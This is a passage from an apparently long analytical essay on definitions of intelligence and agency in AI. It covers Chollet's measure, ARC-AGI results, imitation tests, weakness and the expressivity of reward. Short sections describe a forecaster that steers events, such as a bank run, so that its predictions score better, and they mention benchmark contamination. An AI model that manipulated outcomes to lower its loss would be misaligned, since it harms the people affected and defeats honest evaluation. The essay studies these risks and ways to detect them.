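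The two systems behave differently when there is another way to reduce error. Chen describes a comedian who hopes to slip at the perfect moment and makes his prediction come true by falling over. Similarly, a forecaster that wanted low error and could choose its own questions would ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow and ignore the weather. A system that had learned only to turn questions into probabilities would have no reason to prefer the easy question.

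### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor that publishes its forecasts can influence events to make them easier to predict, even if it has no body. Suppose that a widely trusted system announces the chance that a bank will fail this week. If it announces less than 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it announces 50 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent would therefore both be accurate, but the forecast of 99 per cent has a lower average log loss (0.08 bits rather than 0.29) because the outcome is closer to certain. A system that chose its announcements to minimise this loss would announce 99 per cent and so help to ruin the bank, without placing any value on its ruin.

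This is the hardest case for a non-optimising definition, because scoring by code length now rewards a system for steering the outcome. A predictor that takes no account of its score can also influence the outcome. It might settle on 5 per cent because it assumes that depositors are calm, or on 99 per cent because it has data on earlier panics, and the bank's future depends on which forecast it gives. That influence has no goal behind it, though, and it should be possible to distinguish it from steering by checking whether the system's forecasts consistently favour whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

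Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because people react to it. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a road. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, drivers avoid the road and the chance falls to 10 per cent. If it is lower, they crowd on to the road and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Any figure the app gives will therefore be wrong, and its score will depend on how drivers react as well as on how much it knows about traffic.

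Whether training encourages a model to influence what it predicts depends on where the data come from. If developers train the model on an archive of old text, its predictions can't change the text, so training can't reward influence. If they publish its forecasts, record what happens and train it again on the results, forecasts that made themselves come true will have low error, and training will strengthen whatever produced them. Developers could instead ask for the chance that a bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast, and score the answer only when they kept it secret. This removes the incentive to influence the outcome, but depositors want to know the chance of failure once the forecast is public. Designs for predictors without goals, such as the proposed Scientist AI, have to solve this problem.

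### Scoring the learner instead of the expert

Once training ends, a predictor may know a great deal but be unable to learn more. Drexler points out that we call children intelligent because they can learn, although they don't perform at a high level in any area, and we call senior experts intelligent because they can solve difficult problems, which they could still do if they lost the ability to learn. Machine learning often separates learning from performance, since developers train a system and then use the result. Drexler thinks that defining superintelligence as outperforming every person at every task obscures this distinction, because a system could be extremely good at learning in general without already being competent at everything.

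In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to those tasks. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) explains that Chollet regards skills as the output of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. Developers can give a system almost any skill by writing in the rules or supplying enough practice, so skill alone is little evidence that the system can handle something new.

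His formula measures all of these in terms of program length. Take the shortest program that performs a task to the required standard. Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the fraction of that program that you could not get from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. Priors, P, are the fraction that the system already contains before it starts. Experience, E, is the relevant new information that it receives during training, as a fraction of the same length. For one task and one course of training, the score depends on

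GD ÷ (P + E).

The full measure weights each task by its value and the standard required, averages over the tasks, and gives more weight to more probable courses of training.

Suppose the solution to a task is 100 bits long, and the best program for the training examples supplies 40 of them, so GD is 0.6. A quick learner starts with 10 relevant bits and receives 40 more, a total of 0.5 when divided by the solution's length, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. A slow learner starts with 60 relevant bits and receives 60 more, some of them repeats of what it failed to learn the first time, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. Both reach the same skill, but the quick learner scores more than twice as high.

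A program whose developers wrote in the entire solution would score 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6, more than the slow learner, although it learns nothing. The measure therefore works well only if the developers could not have prepared for the tasks. Like universal intelligence, it is impossible to calculate exactly.

Chen objects that people don't learn at a constant rate. One student may learn the first 90 per cent of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly but finishes sooner. Chollet's formula can handle this by setting a required standard, but the evaluator chooses the standard, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent could reverse the students' order. Chen also notes that many real problems have no agreed right answer, and that Chollet's solution of using human intelligence as the reference point makes the definition less universal.

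None of this requires the learner to have goals of its own. The evaluator chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success. A pure sequence predictor could score extremely well if it learned new patterns from very few examples.

### What the ARC tests have shown

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test for this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as mirroring the grid or recolouring certain cells, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting, so that all solvers start with similar prior knowledge. The designers keep the test puzzles secret.

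AI systems did poorly on the original version for about five years. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent, at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Pfister and Jud argued that this was not evidence of much intelligence, because every puzzle can be solved by combining operations from a small, fixed set. A system with enough computing power can try a huge number of combinations and check each one against the examples before submitting an answer. In most real situations, you can't test a solution thousands of times before acting.

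A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, remained difficult for less than two years. The best competition score rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Some of the progress on both versions may reflect familiarity with the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation believes that developers, intentionally or not, had trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the models had less need to adapt to new ones.

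ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The designers used a compression test to check that the games were different enough. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that could play both was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined.

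In a static puzzle, the solver sees all the evidence at once, but in the games the player has to decide what evidence to collect, build a model of how the game works, figure out the objective and plan a way to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) notes that the penalty for inefficiency is quadratic, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit.

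This partly answers Pfister and Jud, because the test now penalises trying everything in the game itself, though it still doesn't penalise thinking. Once a system has built an accurate model of a game, it can test any number of plans inside that model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have AI models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and plan within it. Trying many plans still works, but only after the system has learned how the game behaves, and that learning is what the test aims to measure.

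The scores rose very quickly. The standard setup gives every model the same simple software for playing, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
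| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup, at 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in one adapted run. Once a frontier model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although the organisers had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they won.

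The records of play also count against Chen's view that AI systems lack the ability to keep updating their predictions. In a maze game with moving guards, GPT-6 Astra, which could run code, wrote one program to model the patrols and another to check its predictions against what it saw. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a smaller open model. The system records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in its own files, and it scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can therefore still learn a new game from its notes and the text in its context, so Drexler's expert, with learning switched off, does not quite describe it.

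GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by nearly 30 points, and it is unclear which one measures the model. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because a person playing the games would not forget their reasoning after every move. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, and it also tests whether a model can identify what is worth writing down. Zeng and colleagues use a third kind of setup, which gives the model instructions on how to investigate, so some of the prior knowledge comes from the people who designed the setup.

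Even a perfect score leaves most of Chollet's formula unmeasured. Counting actions measures experience within the game, but not the enormous amount of text and practice that went into the model beforehand. AlexNot's 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is far below the leading scores, but it might compare much better if we could divide each system's result by everything its developers had put in. Nobody has measured human players' years of prior experience in bits either. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

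The interactive games come closer than the puzzles to testing agency, since a player has to choose actions that serve an objective. *ARC-AGI-3* calls part of this "goal-setting" and refers to the agent's "own intrinsic drive". But the designers decide how to win each game before the system sees it. A system that wins has inferred the evaluator's goal and acted on it during the game. This takes considerable skill and goes beyond pure prediction, but it does not show that the system pursues any goal outside the game.

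### What the tasks are a sample of

Every score in this section depends on which days of weather, grid puzzles or games the evaluator chose to include. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes sampling from the games that people might design and enjoy. It points out that a universal distribution, like the one in Legg and Hutter's formula, would consist mostly of games that nobody would want to build or play. A system could do very well on either collection and poorly on the other.

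How models compare also depends on the mix of tasks. If one model scores 90 per cent on coding and 50 on writing reports, and another scores 70 on both, they tie at 70 on an index that weights the two tasks equally. But in a company where three-quarters of the work is writing reports, the first model would average 60 and the second 70.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the index and the company's work give the same abilities different weights. If we treat intelligence as a single hidden quantity, we have to decide which result is closer to the truth, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* holds that any such choice of weights would be arbitrary.

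Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that we want systems which do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the others, and that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. They keep only the first. If Q is a probability distribution over tasks, and f(t) is a model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, then its generality is its expected performance:

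E = the average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q.

Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three. Another assumes handball and badminton are representative, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence", but the sports make incompatible demands, and no single quantity captures them all. They also show that models which do better on ARC don't reliably do better in human preference ratings or on tasks such as extracting information from text. So even if an underlying property exists, these tests may not measure it.

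They add that testing on many tasks gives a stronger guarantee about performance on new ones. With n tasks, the bound on the likely gap between test results and later performance shrinks by a factor of about √n, so it is about ten times tighter with 100 tasks than with one. This holds only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so a high score on the imaginary index would guarantee little about the company's work. The choice of Q is therefore as important for generality as the choice of environments is for universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula is close to a special case in which Q favours simple environments and performance means reward.

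Two models may also have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a measure of generality. They arrange tasks by difficulty and take the inverse of how widely a model's successes are spread. But a more capable model can get a much lower score on this measure. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of 0.29 and a generality of 3.46, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a spread of 9.13 and a generality of 0.11. The measure describes how predictably a model's performance falls off, and seems useful only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

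Average performance on a stated range of tasks is still clearer to report than intelligence, and it applies equally well to a translator, a forecaster or a robot, whether or not it has goals. But it measures the competence of Drexler's expert and leaves out the child's ability to learn. A system that learned a task from three examples gets the same score as one that needed three million if both now perform it equally well, and that difference in learning matters a great deal for predicting what either could do next.

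## Expressibility: scoring the range of what a system can represent or reproduce

Average performance on a set of tasks depends on which tasks the evaluator picks. Some researchers instead compare systems by how many behaviours they can copy, how many answers they can produce, or how many possibilities their rules leave open. These comparisons don't require ranking outcomes from bad to good. "Expressibility" is a convenient label for this shared approach, but the literature has no standard definition of intelligence under that name, and most of these researchers use other terms. The nearest technical term, "generative expressivity", describes a training objective rather than a system's intelligence. As Bennett (2026) explains in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Gladstone, Ji and Du use it for the largest number of distinct kinds of output that a model can retain while doing as well as possible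 on that objective.

### Ranking systems by imitation

In the Turing test, a person converses with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Dan Mitropolsky's *What is Intelligence? Or "Distinguishability is All You Need"* (2026) lets any system take the person's place. To compare systems A and B, an experimenter tells A to pretend to be B, and tells a copy of B that its partner is equally likely to be A or another copy of B. B asks whatever it likes and then guesses which one it is talking to. A is at least as intelligent as B, written A ≥ B, if B guesses correctly with probability at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance whose size the paper leaves open. A is strictly more intelligent than B if A ≥ B and B fails to imitate A.

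Mitropolsky reasons that A can then do everything B can do, at least as far as B can tell. He compares this with pseudorandom numbers, which can replace truly random ones in any practical use if no practical algorithm can tell them apart. He also thinks publication will harm the test less than it harms a benchmark. Models can memorise the answers to a published benchmark, but training a model on descriptions of this test should only make it better at questioning and imitating, the skills the test measures.

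To rank more than two systems, we need the relation to be transitive, so that A ≥ B and B ≥ C imply A ≥ C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a special class of systems, and for a modified test in which the questioner can consult a fresh copy of itself. Suppose B asks its partner to imitate C. A's imitation of C must look to B just like B's own, or B would catch A. If C could tell the two imitations apart, B could catch A by asking its fresh copy to play C and judge the transcripts. So A's imitation of C is as good as B's, which already fools C. The proof assumes that systems will use these strategies, and that their imitations don't depend on what came earlier in the conversation.

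Even if the comparison were transitive, it would not rank all agents in a single order. Mitropolsky writes that any two agents are always comparable, but a system that speaks only French and one that speaks only Japanese could not imitate each other without being detected at once, so neither would rank at least as high as the other.

The ranking also depends on how well B can tell a copy of itself from an imitator. If B always guesses that it is talking to itself, it is right half the time, and even a program that never replies counts as at least as intelligent as B, however good B is at mathematics. The opposite case, a trivial program that is very good at detecting imitators, is worse. If its copies share a secret cryptographic key, each can ask its partner to sign a message, and even a brilliant imitator will fail unless it can break the signature scheme. Mitropolsky suggests letting the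 imitator question B beforehand, which would help it learn B's habits but not forge B's signature. He says tests between leading models are under way but gives no results.

### Producing more examples of a concept

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, asks for something more general than copying a particular system. On Ng's definition, intelligence is the ability to take some examples of a concept and generate further examples of the same concept. An evaluator chooses a set of judges, F, which may be people or programs. Each judge f gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and a rule σ, such as taking the average, combines the scores for a whole set. If S is the set of original examples and Ŝ is the set that the system generates, the gap between them is

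Δ = the largest value of |σ(f(S)) − σ(f(Ŝ))|, over all judges f in F.

The system is ε-intelligent for that concept if Δ is no greater than ε. Suppose the concept is the drawing style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio. One judge gives real frames an average of 0.9 for authenticity and generated frames 0.85. Another gives the two sets 0.8 and 0.6. The larger gap is 0.2, so the system passes with a tolerance of 0.25 and fails with 0.1.

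Ng presents other definitions as special cases. The Turing test uses the concept "human responses" and human judges. Legg and Hutter's measure uses the concept "behaviour that maximises reward in this environment", with the reward signal as judge. Pursuing a goal is then one thing a system can reproduce, alongside drawing and translating, and an intelligence is more general if it covers more concepts. Ng doesn't require learning or consciousness, and accepts systems that rely on memorisation if their output fits the concept.

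This measure is too permissive. A photocopier that returns exactly the examples it was given has a gap of zero for every judge and every concept it can copy. Requiring new examples would exclude it, but then someone has to decide how different they must be. It may also be unclear which concept is being tested. Ng points out that a horse and a car both belong to the concept of transport, so a system shown a horse might correctly reply with a car, a donkey or a statue of a horse, depending on what the evaluator had in mind. Ng answers that concepts become prominent because they meet human needs or suit some other environment. That may explain why we test some concepts and not others, but it means the evaluator's purposes determine what the score measures.

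### Memorising and knowing

A photocopier adds nothing to what it receives, and a lookup table adds nothing to what it stores. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to separate such systems from those that grasp a pattern. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log₂N(S) ÷ C(S),

where C is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not make the other any shorter to describe.

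A multiplication table for single digits has 81 entries of about 7 bits each. Adding roughly 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying turns the table into an algorithm that can multiply numbers of any length.

| System | Length in bits (C) | log₂N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table up to 9 × 9 | 567 | 6.3 | 0.011 |
| Table up to 99 × 99 | about 137,000 | 13.3 | 0.0001 |
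| Algorithm, 10-digit numbers | 667 | 66 | 0.1 |
| Algorithm, 100-digit numbers | 667 | 664 | 1.0 |

A bigger table has a lower density, whereas the algorithm's density rises without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says a system knows a domain if its length stays fixed while its density grows in this way, and merely memorises if it needs more storage for every new answer. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, it would need more than 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a real machine that converses well on any subject must be doing something other than looking up replies.

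That argument against lookup tables is convincing, but the definition of knowing has problems. Choi denies that a circuit for adding 32-bit numbers knows addition, since longer numbers need a bigger circuit. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, yet Choi counts it as knowing its domains and calls the limit an engineering constraint. The unlimited growth in density also depends on treating independence as all or nothing. Choi concedes that if independence comes in degrees, all the algorithm's products are recombinations of about 100 basic facts, and its density stays roughly constant. The algorithm still does better than a growing table.

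A more basic problem is that the measure "makes no reference to correctness". A program that repeats whatever number someone types in is very short and never needs to grow. Its possible outputs are as numerous and as independent as its inputs, so it knows its domain by Choi's criterion. Choi says that the definition would be refuted by a system that has unlimited density but that nobody would call intelligent, and that no such system is known. The echo program seems to be one. Requiring correct answers would not exclude it, because it always repeats numbers correctly. To exclude it, the evaluator would have to choose a domain harder than copying.

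### Weakness, or how much a rule leaves open

Michael Timothy Bennett counts something else: the possibilities that a rule permits. Bennett starts with a finite vocabulary of facts that a system can register or bring about. A statement is a set of these facts that can all hold together. The extension of a statement consists of every statement that includes it, and its weakness is the size of that extension:

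w(l) = the number of statements y in the language such that l ⊆ y.

"It is raining" is weaker than "it is raining and windy", because it is compatible with a larger number of complete descriptions of the weather. Shorter statements are often weaker, but "all things are blue crabs" is short and rules out almost everything.

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) gives an example with six possible cases. The learner knows which of cases 1, 2 and 4 are correct, and has not yet seen the others.

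| Case | Relevant facts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | j, k, z | Correct |
| 2 | k | Incorrect |
| 3 | j | Not yet met |
| 4 | j, k, z | Correct |
| 5 | j, k | Not yet met |
| 6 | j, k | Not yet met |

Two rules fit the evidence. The rule "z" is the shortest and permits only cases 1 and 4. The rule "j and k" is longer but weaker, since it also permits cases 5 and 6. According to Bennett, the probability that a rule will generalise to a larger task is

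2^(unmet cases that the rule permits) ÷ 2^(all unmet cases).

This gives 4/8 for "j and k" and 1/8 for "z". Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest rule that fits is both necessary and sufficient to maximise the chance of generalising, while choosing the shortest is neither. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* restates this as the result that no other way of choosing between rules learns from fewer examples.

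The result depends heavily on what counts as generalising. The eight possibilities are the sets of unmet cases that could turn out to be correct. The formula gives credit to a rule for every set it permits in full, with no penalty for permitting too much. If only case 5 turned out to be correct, a learner using the weaker rule would wrongly accept case 6. If a rule had to sort all three unmet cases correctly, each rule would match only one of the eight possibilities, so both would have a 1/8 chance of generalising.

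Bennett's later work is clearer about this. Bennett reports having "repaired and restated" the original result in a 2025 thesis, and proves a version in which future tasks only add required outputs and never forbid any. Under that assumption, a rule that leaves more open is bound to do better. This is a reasonable way to choose a rule when excluding something useful does more harm than allowing something useless, but many tasks are not like that. A security guard, for example, has to keep intruders out as well as let legitimate visitors in.

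### Testing weakness against length

Bennett's experiments do penalise a rule for permitting too much. A small program learned binary addition and multiplication from eight-bit strings, with four bits of input and four of output, so each operation had 16 strings. The program was given some of the strings, built the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fit them, and then used each rule to fill in a missing bit in all 16. The table shows how often each rule reproduced the whole set exactly.

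| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did 1.1 to 5 times as well as the shortest. (The 2026 abstract says it beat the shortest rule "by 110–500%", which overstates the result, because five times as well is 400 per cent better.) Both ends of that range come from trials with six examples, where the choice of rule made no clear difference for addition and few rules for multiplication succeeded. The results with 14 examples are more persuasive. Bennett (2022) adds in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* that the shortest rule never succeeded in a trial where the weakest one failed.

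These tasks are tiny, and the rival measures shortness by the number of facts in a rule rather than the length of the shortest program. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also presents an older argument for short rules as a basic connection between learning and compression. Only about a million rules take 20 bits to write down. If a rule is wrong on more than 10 per cent of cases, the chance that it fits 200 random examples is at most 0.9²⁰⁰. Even if all million rules were that bad, the chance that any of them would fit would be less than one in a thousand. So a 20-bit rule that fits all 200 examples is very probably accurate on further cases from the same source.

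The theorem holds however the cases are distributed, and it does penalise a rule for permitting too much. But it would work just as well for any list of a million rules fixed in advance, short or not. Shortness matters here because it keeps the list small, which partly supports Bennett's view that the form of a rule has no special importance. The theorem also doesn't cover cases from a different source, where Bennett's argument is meant to apply.

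Bennett has since renamed weakness "freedom", because people disliked the old name, and tested it on small neural networks. In each of 30 artificial worlds, networks learned to generate twelve kinds of output, some much more common than others, and were then tested on all twelve equally often. Bennett's method chose the network with the broadest range from those that had done nearly as well as the best in validation. This raised the success rate within eight attempts from 31.7 to 38.9 per cent, with an improvement in 29 of the 30 worlds. However, Bennett designed the test so that breadth would matter, and the method used unlabelled examples from the test contexts, which the rival method did not use.

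Bennett also presents weakness as an objective alternative to AIXI, whose performance depends on the choice of reference machine. But weakness depends on the vocabulary. Suppose one rule permits two cases that the system hasn't encountered, and another permits one different case. If a richer vocabulary divides that one case into ten, the second rule becomes the weaker one. Bennett replies that a system's body and circuits fix its vocabulary. This removes the arbitrary choice for one system, but doesn't provide a common scale for comparing systems with different bodies.

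The tasks that Bennett applies weakness to can depend on a ranking of outcomes, although weakness itself does not rank them. In Bennett's example, "play chess" and "play chess and win" are different tasks, and the rules of the game can supply the correct answers only for the first. Bennett assumes that an embodied agent's urges, such as hunger, rank its decisions by preference and determine when a result is good enough. In the arithmetic experiments, Bennett supplied the correct answers. The learner therefore needs a standard of correctness, which can come from its own preferences or from an evaluator.

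### A program that writes everything

A few lines of code can print every possible string of characters, starting with the shortest. Given enough time, the program will print every proof, every novel and the correct answer to every question that can be answered in writing. If intelligence were the range of what a system can produce, no system could be more intelligent than this program.

In *The Library of Babel* (1941), Jorge Luis Borges imagined a finite version of this, a library containing every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, 80 characters to a line and 25 possible symbols. Christoph Kirsch, in the undated lecture *What is Intelligence?*, uses the library to argue that containing every truth is worthless without a way to find one. Picking out one of the 25^1,312,000 books takes about 6.1 million bits, as many as it takes to write the book down, so the library adds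 no information for someone who already knows where to look.

All the accounts in this family need some kind of selection to exclude the printing program. It fails Mitropolsky's test because it cannot give the right reply at the right moment. Ng's judges would reject it because nearly everything it prints is gibberish. Choi's definition gives it no credit because it ignores its input. Bennett considers only rules that are correct for the known task. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that a library is not intelligent, because they require that knowledge be usable for some purpose.

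This problem arises in practice with language models. They usually give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so in principle each model can write every string, and Bennett accepts that a raw count of permitted outputs cannot rank them. In one of Bennett's examples, two generators attempt a task in which each of three answers is equally likely to be the right one. The first gives two of the answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The second gives the three answers probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. Although the second generator permits all three answers, it finds the right one within two attempts only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the first.

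Running time matters as well as probability. A short program could answer any mathematical question that has a proof by checking every string until it found a proof of one answer or the other. By Choi's criterion, this program should count as knowing a great deal of mathematics, because the measure penalises a program's length but not its running time. But even a much smaller search can take far too long. Kirsch gives the example of a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Checking a billion of them each second would take about 40 trillion years.

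Selection brings back optimisation in a limited sense. An evaluator that separates right answers from wrong ones creates a two-level ranking, and a search moves up that ranking when it finds a right answer. A system that finds the only valid proof among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely strings would score 1,000 bits of optimisation power. But an answer's rank doesn't depend on what happens after someone reads it. The product of 123 and 456 is 56,088 whether the person who asked becomes rich or goes bankrupt as a result. A system can therefore search very effectively for correct answers without preferring any state of the world outside the search, so selection does not by itself give the system a goal of its own.

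### Inventing a new language

The printing program also leaves out meaning, which a string has only within a language. Kirsch, who says that an AI generated the whole lecture, defines intelligence as developing new formal languages, or new properties that existing languages can express. This requires finding and understanding promising truths that nobody has yet proved.

The argument begins with a proof by Georg Cantor. We can put all finite texts into one endless list, shortest first, but no such list can contain every set of whole numbers. Given any list of such sets, S₁, S₂, S₃, …, we can build a new set that contains 1 exactly when S₁ does not, contains 2 exactly when S₂ does not, and so on. The new set differs from every set on the list, so the list is incomplete. There are therefore more sets than texts to describe them, and no single language can describe them all. Kirsch regards calculus,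 musical notation and double-entry bookkeeping as advances because they let people express things that older notations could not.

In Kirsch's account, finding a truth is a clearer sign of intelligence than proving it. For example, Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians have since assumed it is true and built on it without a proof.

Kirsch also claims that nobody can automate the step to a new language because no mechanical procedure produces the next axiom, but this conclusion does not follow. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic can prove every truth about numbers, but his proof does not show that people can overcome this limit while machines cannot. A machine could try new axioms and keep the fruitful ones, as mathematicians do, though neither would be guaranteed to succeed.

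Judging which axioms are fruitful, or which truths are "promising", again requires a standard. The definition is also hard to turn into a score, since nobody can list in advance the languages a system might invent. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, accepts this and treats intelligence as open-ended, so that no number or set of numbers captures it. Goertzel would still measure particular aspects, including joy, growth and skill at achieving goals.

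### Whether imitating an agent is agency

Suppose B is a negotiator that always tries to get the lowest price, and A can imitate it perfectly. While A imitates B, it makes the same offers, rejects the same deals and gets the same discounts. Someone who assumes that A wants a low price can then predict its behaviour as well as they could predict B's. If agency only means that a goal explains the behaviour well, A has agency while it imitates B.

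A low price need not be A's own goal, since A would push the price up just as skilfully if asked to imitate a seller. A goal that disappears when the instructions change belongs to the role, like an actor's ambition to murder the king, which ends with the play. Mitropolsky's test cannot show whether A has some further goal behind its roles, such as fooling the questioner, because the transcripts could be identical whether A wanted to succeed or only computed what B would probably say next.

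Even a pure sequence predictor could be used to imitate B. Given records of B's past negotiations, it would assign a probability to each possible next word. If a person or program repeatedly picks a word using those probabilities and adds it to the record, this produces an imitation of B that responds to the other party. The predictor's outputs now affect its inputs, and the whole system can pursue a low price although the predictor alone cannot. The distinction between a role and a system's own goal may also matter little to the other party, because an imitation of a fraudster can steal real money if it can send real emails.

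### Tasks that no reward can express

Expressibility also limits the evaluator, who can use a reward-based definition to test a system only on tasks that a reward can describe. Some simple tasks can't be described this way. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) study this limit for rewards that depend only on the current state and the agent's action, not on earlier events.

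Imagine a gardening robot with two states, morning and evening, which always alternate. In each state it can water either the roses or the beans. Its owner wants it to water one bed in the morning and the other in the evening, in either order. So two of its four possible policies are acceptable, and a reward that expressed the task would make exactly those two optimal. Let the morning rewards be *a* for roses and *b* for beans, and the evening rewards *c* for roses and *d* for beans.

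| Morning | Evening | Acceptable | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roses | Beans | Yes | a + d |
| Beans | Roses | Yes | b + c |
| Roses | Roses | No | a + c |
| Beans | Beans | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, M, the unacceptable ones must also earn 2M between them, and since neither can earn more than M, each earns exactly M. All four policies are then optimal, so the reward cannot separate the policies the owner wants from the ones she doesn't. Making later rewards count for less would not help, because it would only scale *c* and *d* by the same amount.

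The same thing happens if the robot's actions affect which state comes next. If both acceptable policies are optimal from either state, then each action is optimal in both the morning and the evening, so any combination of them is optimal too.

A reward that depends on history solves the problem. The owner could reward the robot each evening only if it waters a different bed from the one it watered that morning, and stop the rewards permanently if it ever changes the order. Legg and Hutter's environments can base rewards on the whole history of actions, so universal intelligence can handle this example. The example is a problem for simpler measures that give a fixed reward for each state and action, because a robot that always did what the owner wanted could score no higher than one that watered only the roses.

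Some preferences can't be expressed as a reward, even one that depends on the complete history. Suppose a doctor has one dose of medicine and two equally ill patients, and thinks that the only fair policy is to toss a coin. The expected reward of tossing the coin is the average of the expected rewards of giving the dose to each patient. It can never be higher than both, so no reward makes the coin toss the only optimal policy. Bennett also briefly mentions tasks with rewards "too rich to express using real numbers". An example would be a preference in which any increase in safety, however small, outweighs any increase in speed, when both can vary continuously.

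These limits also matter when inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. A Markov reward can make any one of the robot's four policies the only optimal one. An observer who saw the robot water the roses every morning and the beans every evening could therefore fit its behaviour perfectly by setting *a* and *d* to 1 and the others to 0. The observer would then conclude that the robot preferred this order and might expect it to resist a change, although a robot that had adopted the owner's actual goal would be indifferent to the order.

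## How agency is defined and measured apart from intelligence

Finding a reward that fits a gardening robot's habits doesn't show that the robot has a goal, because an observer can always find one. We therefore need an account of what it means to have a goal. Some researchers ask whether attributing goals to a system helps an observer explain or predict what it does. Others look inside the system for processes such as planning or search. Neither approach uses intelligence as its criterion, and the two sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same system.

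### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the design stance, someone who knows the program follows its instructions and assumes that it runs without a fault. From the physical stance, an engineer traces the electricity through the machine until it prints a move. This would work in principle, but people usually reserve it for breakdowns, such as when a machine does nothing because it is unplugged. An opponent who can do neither can still take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as if it had beliefs about the board and a desire to win. The opponent works out the best move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expects the computer to play it.

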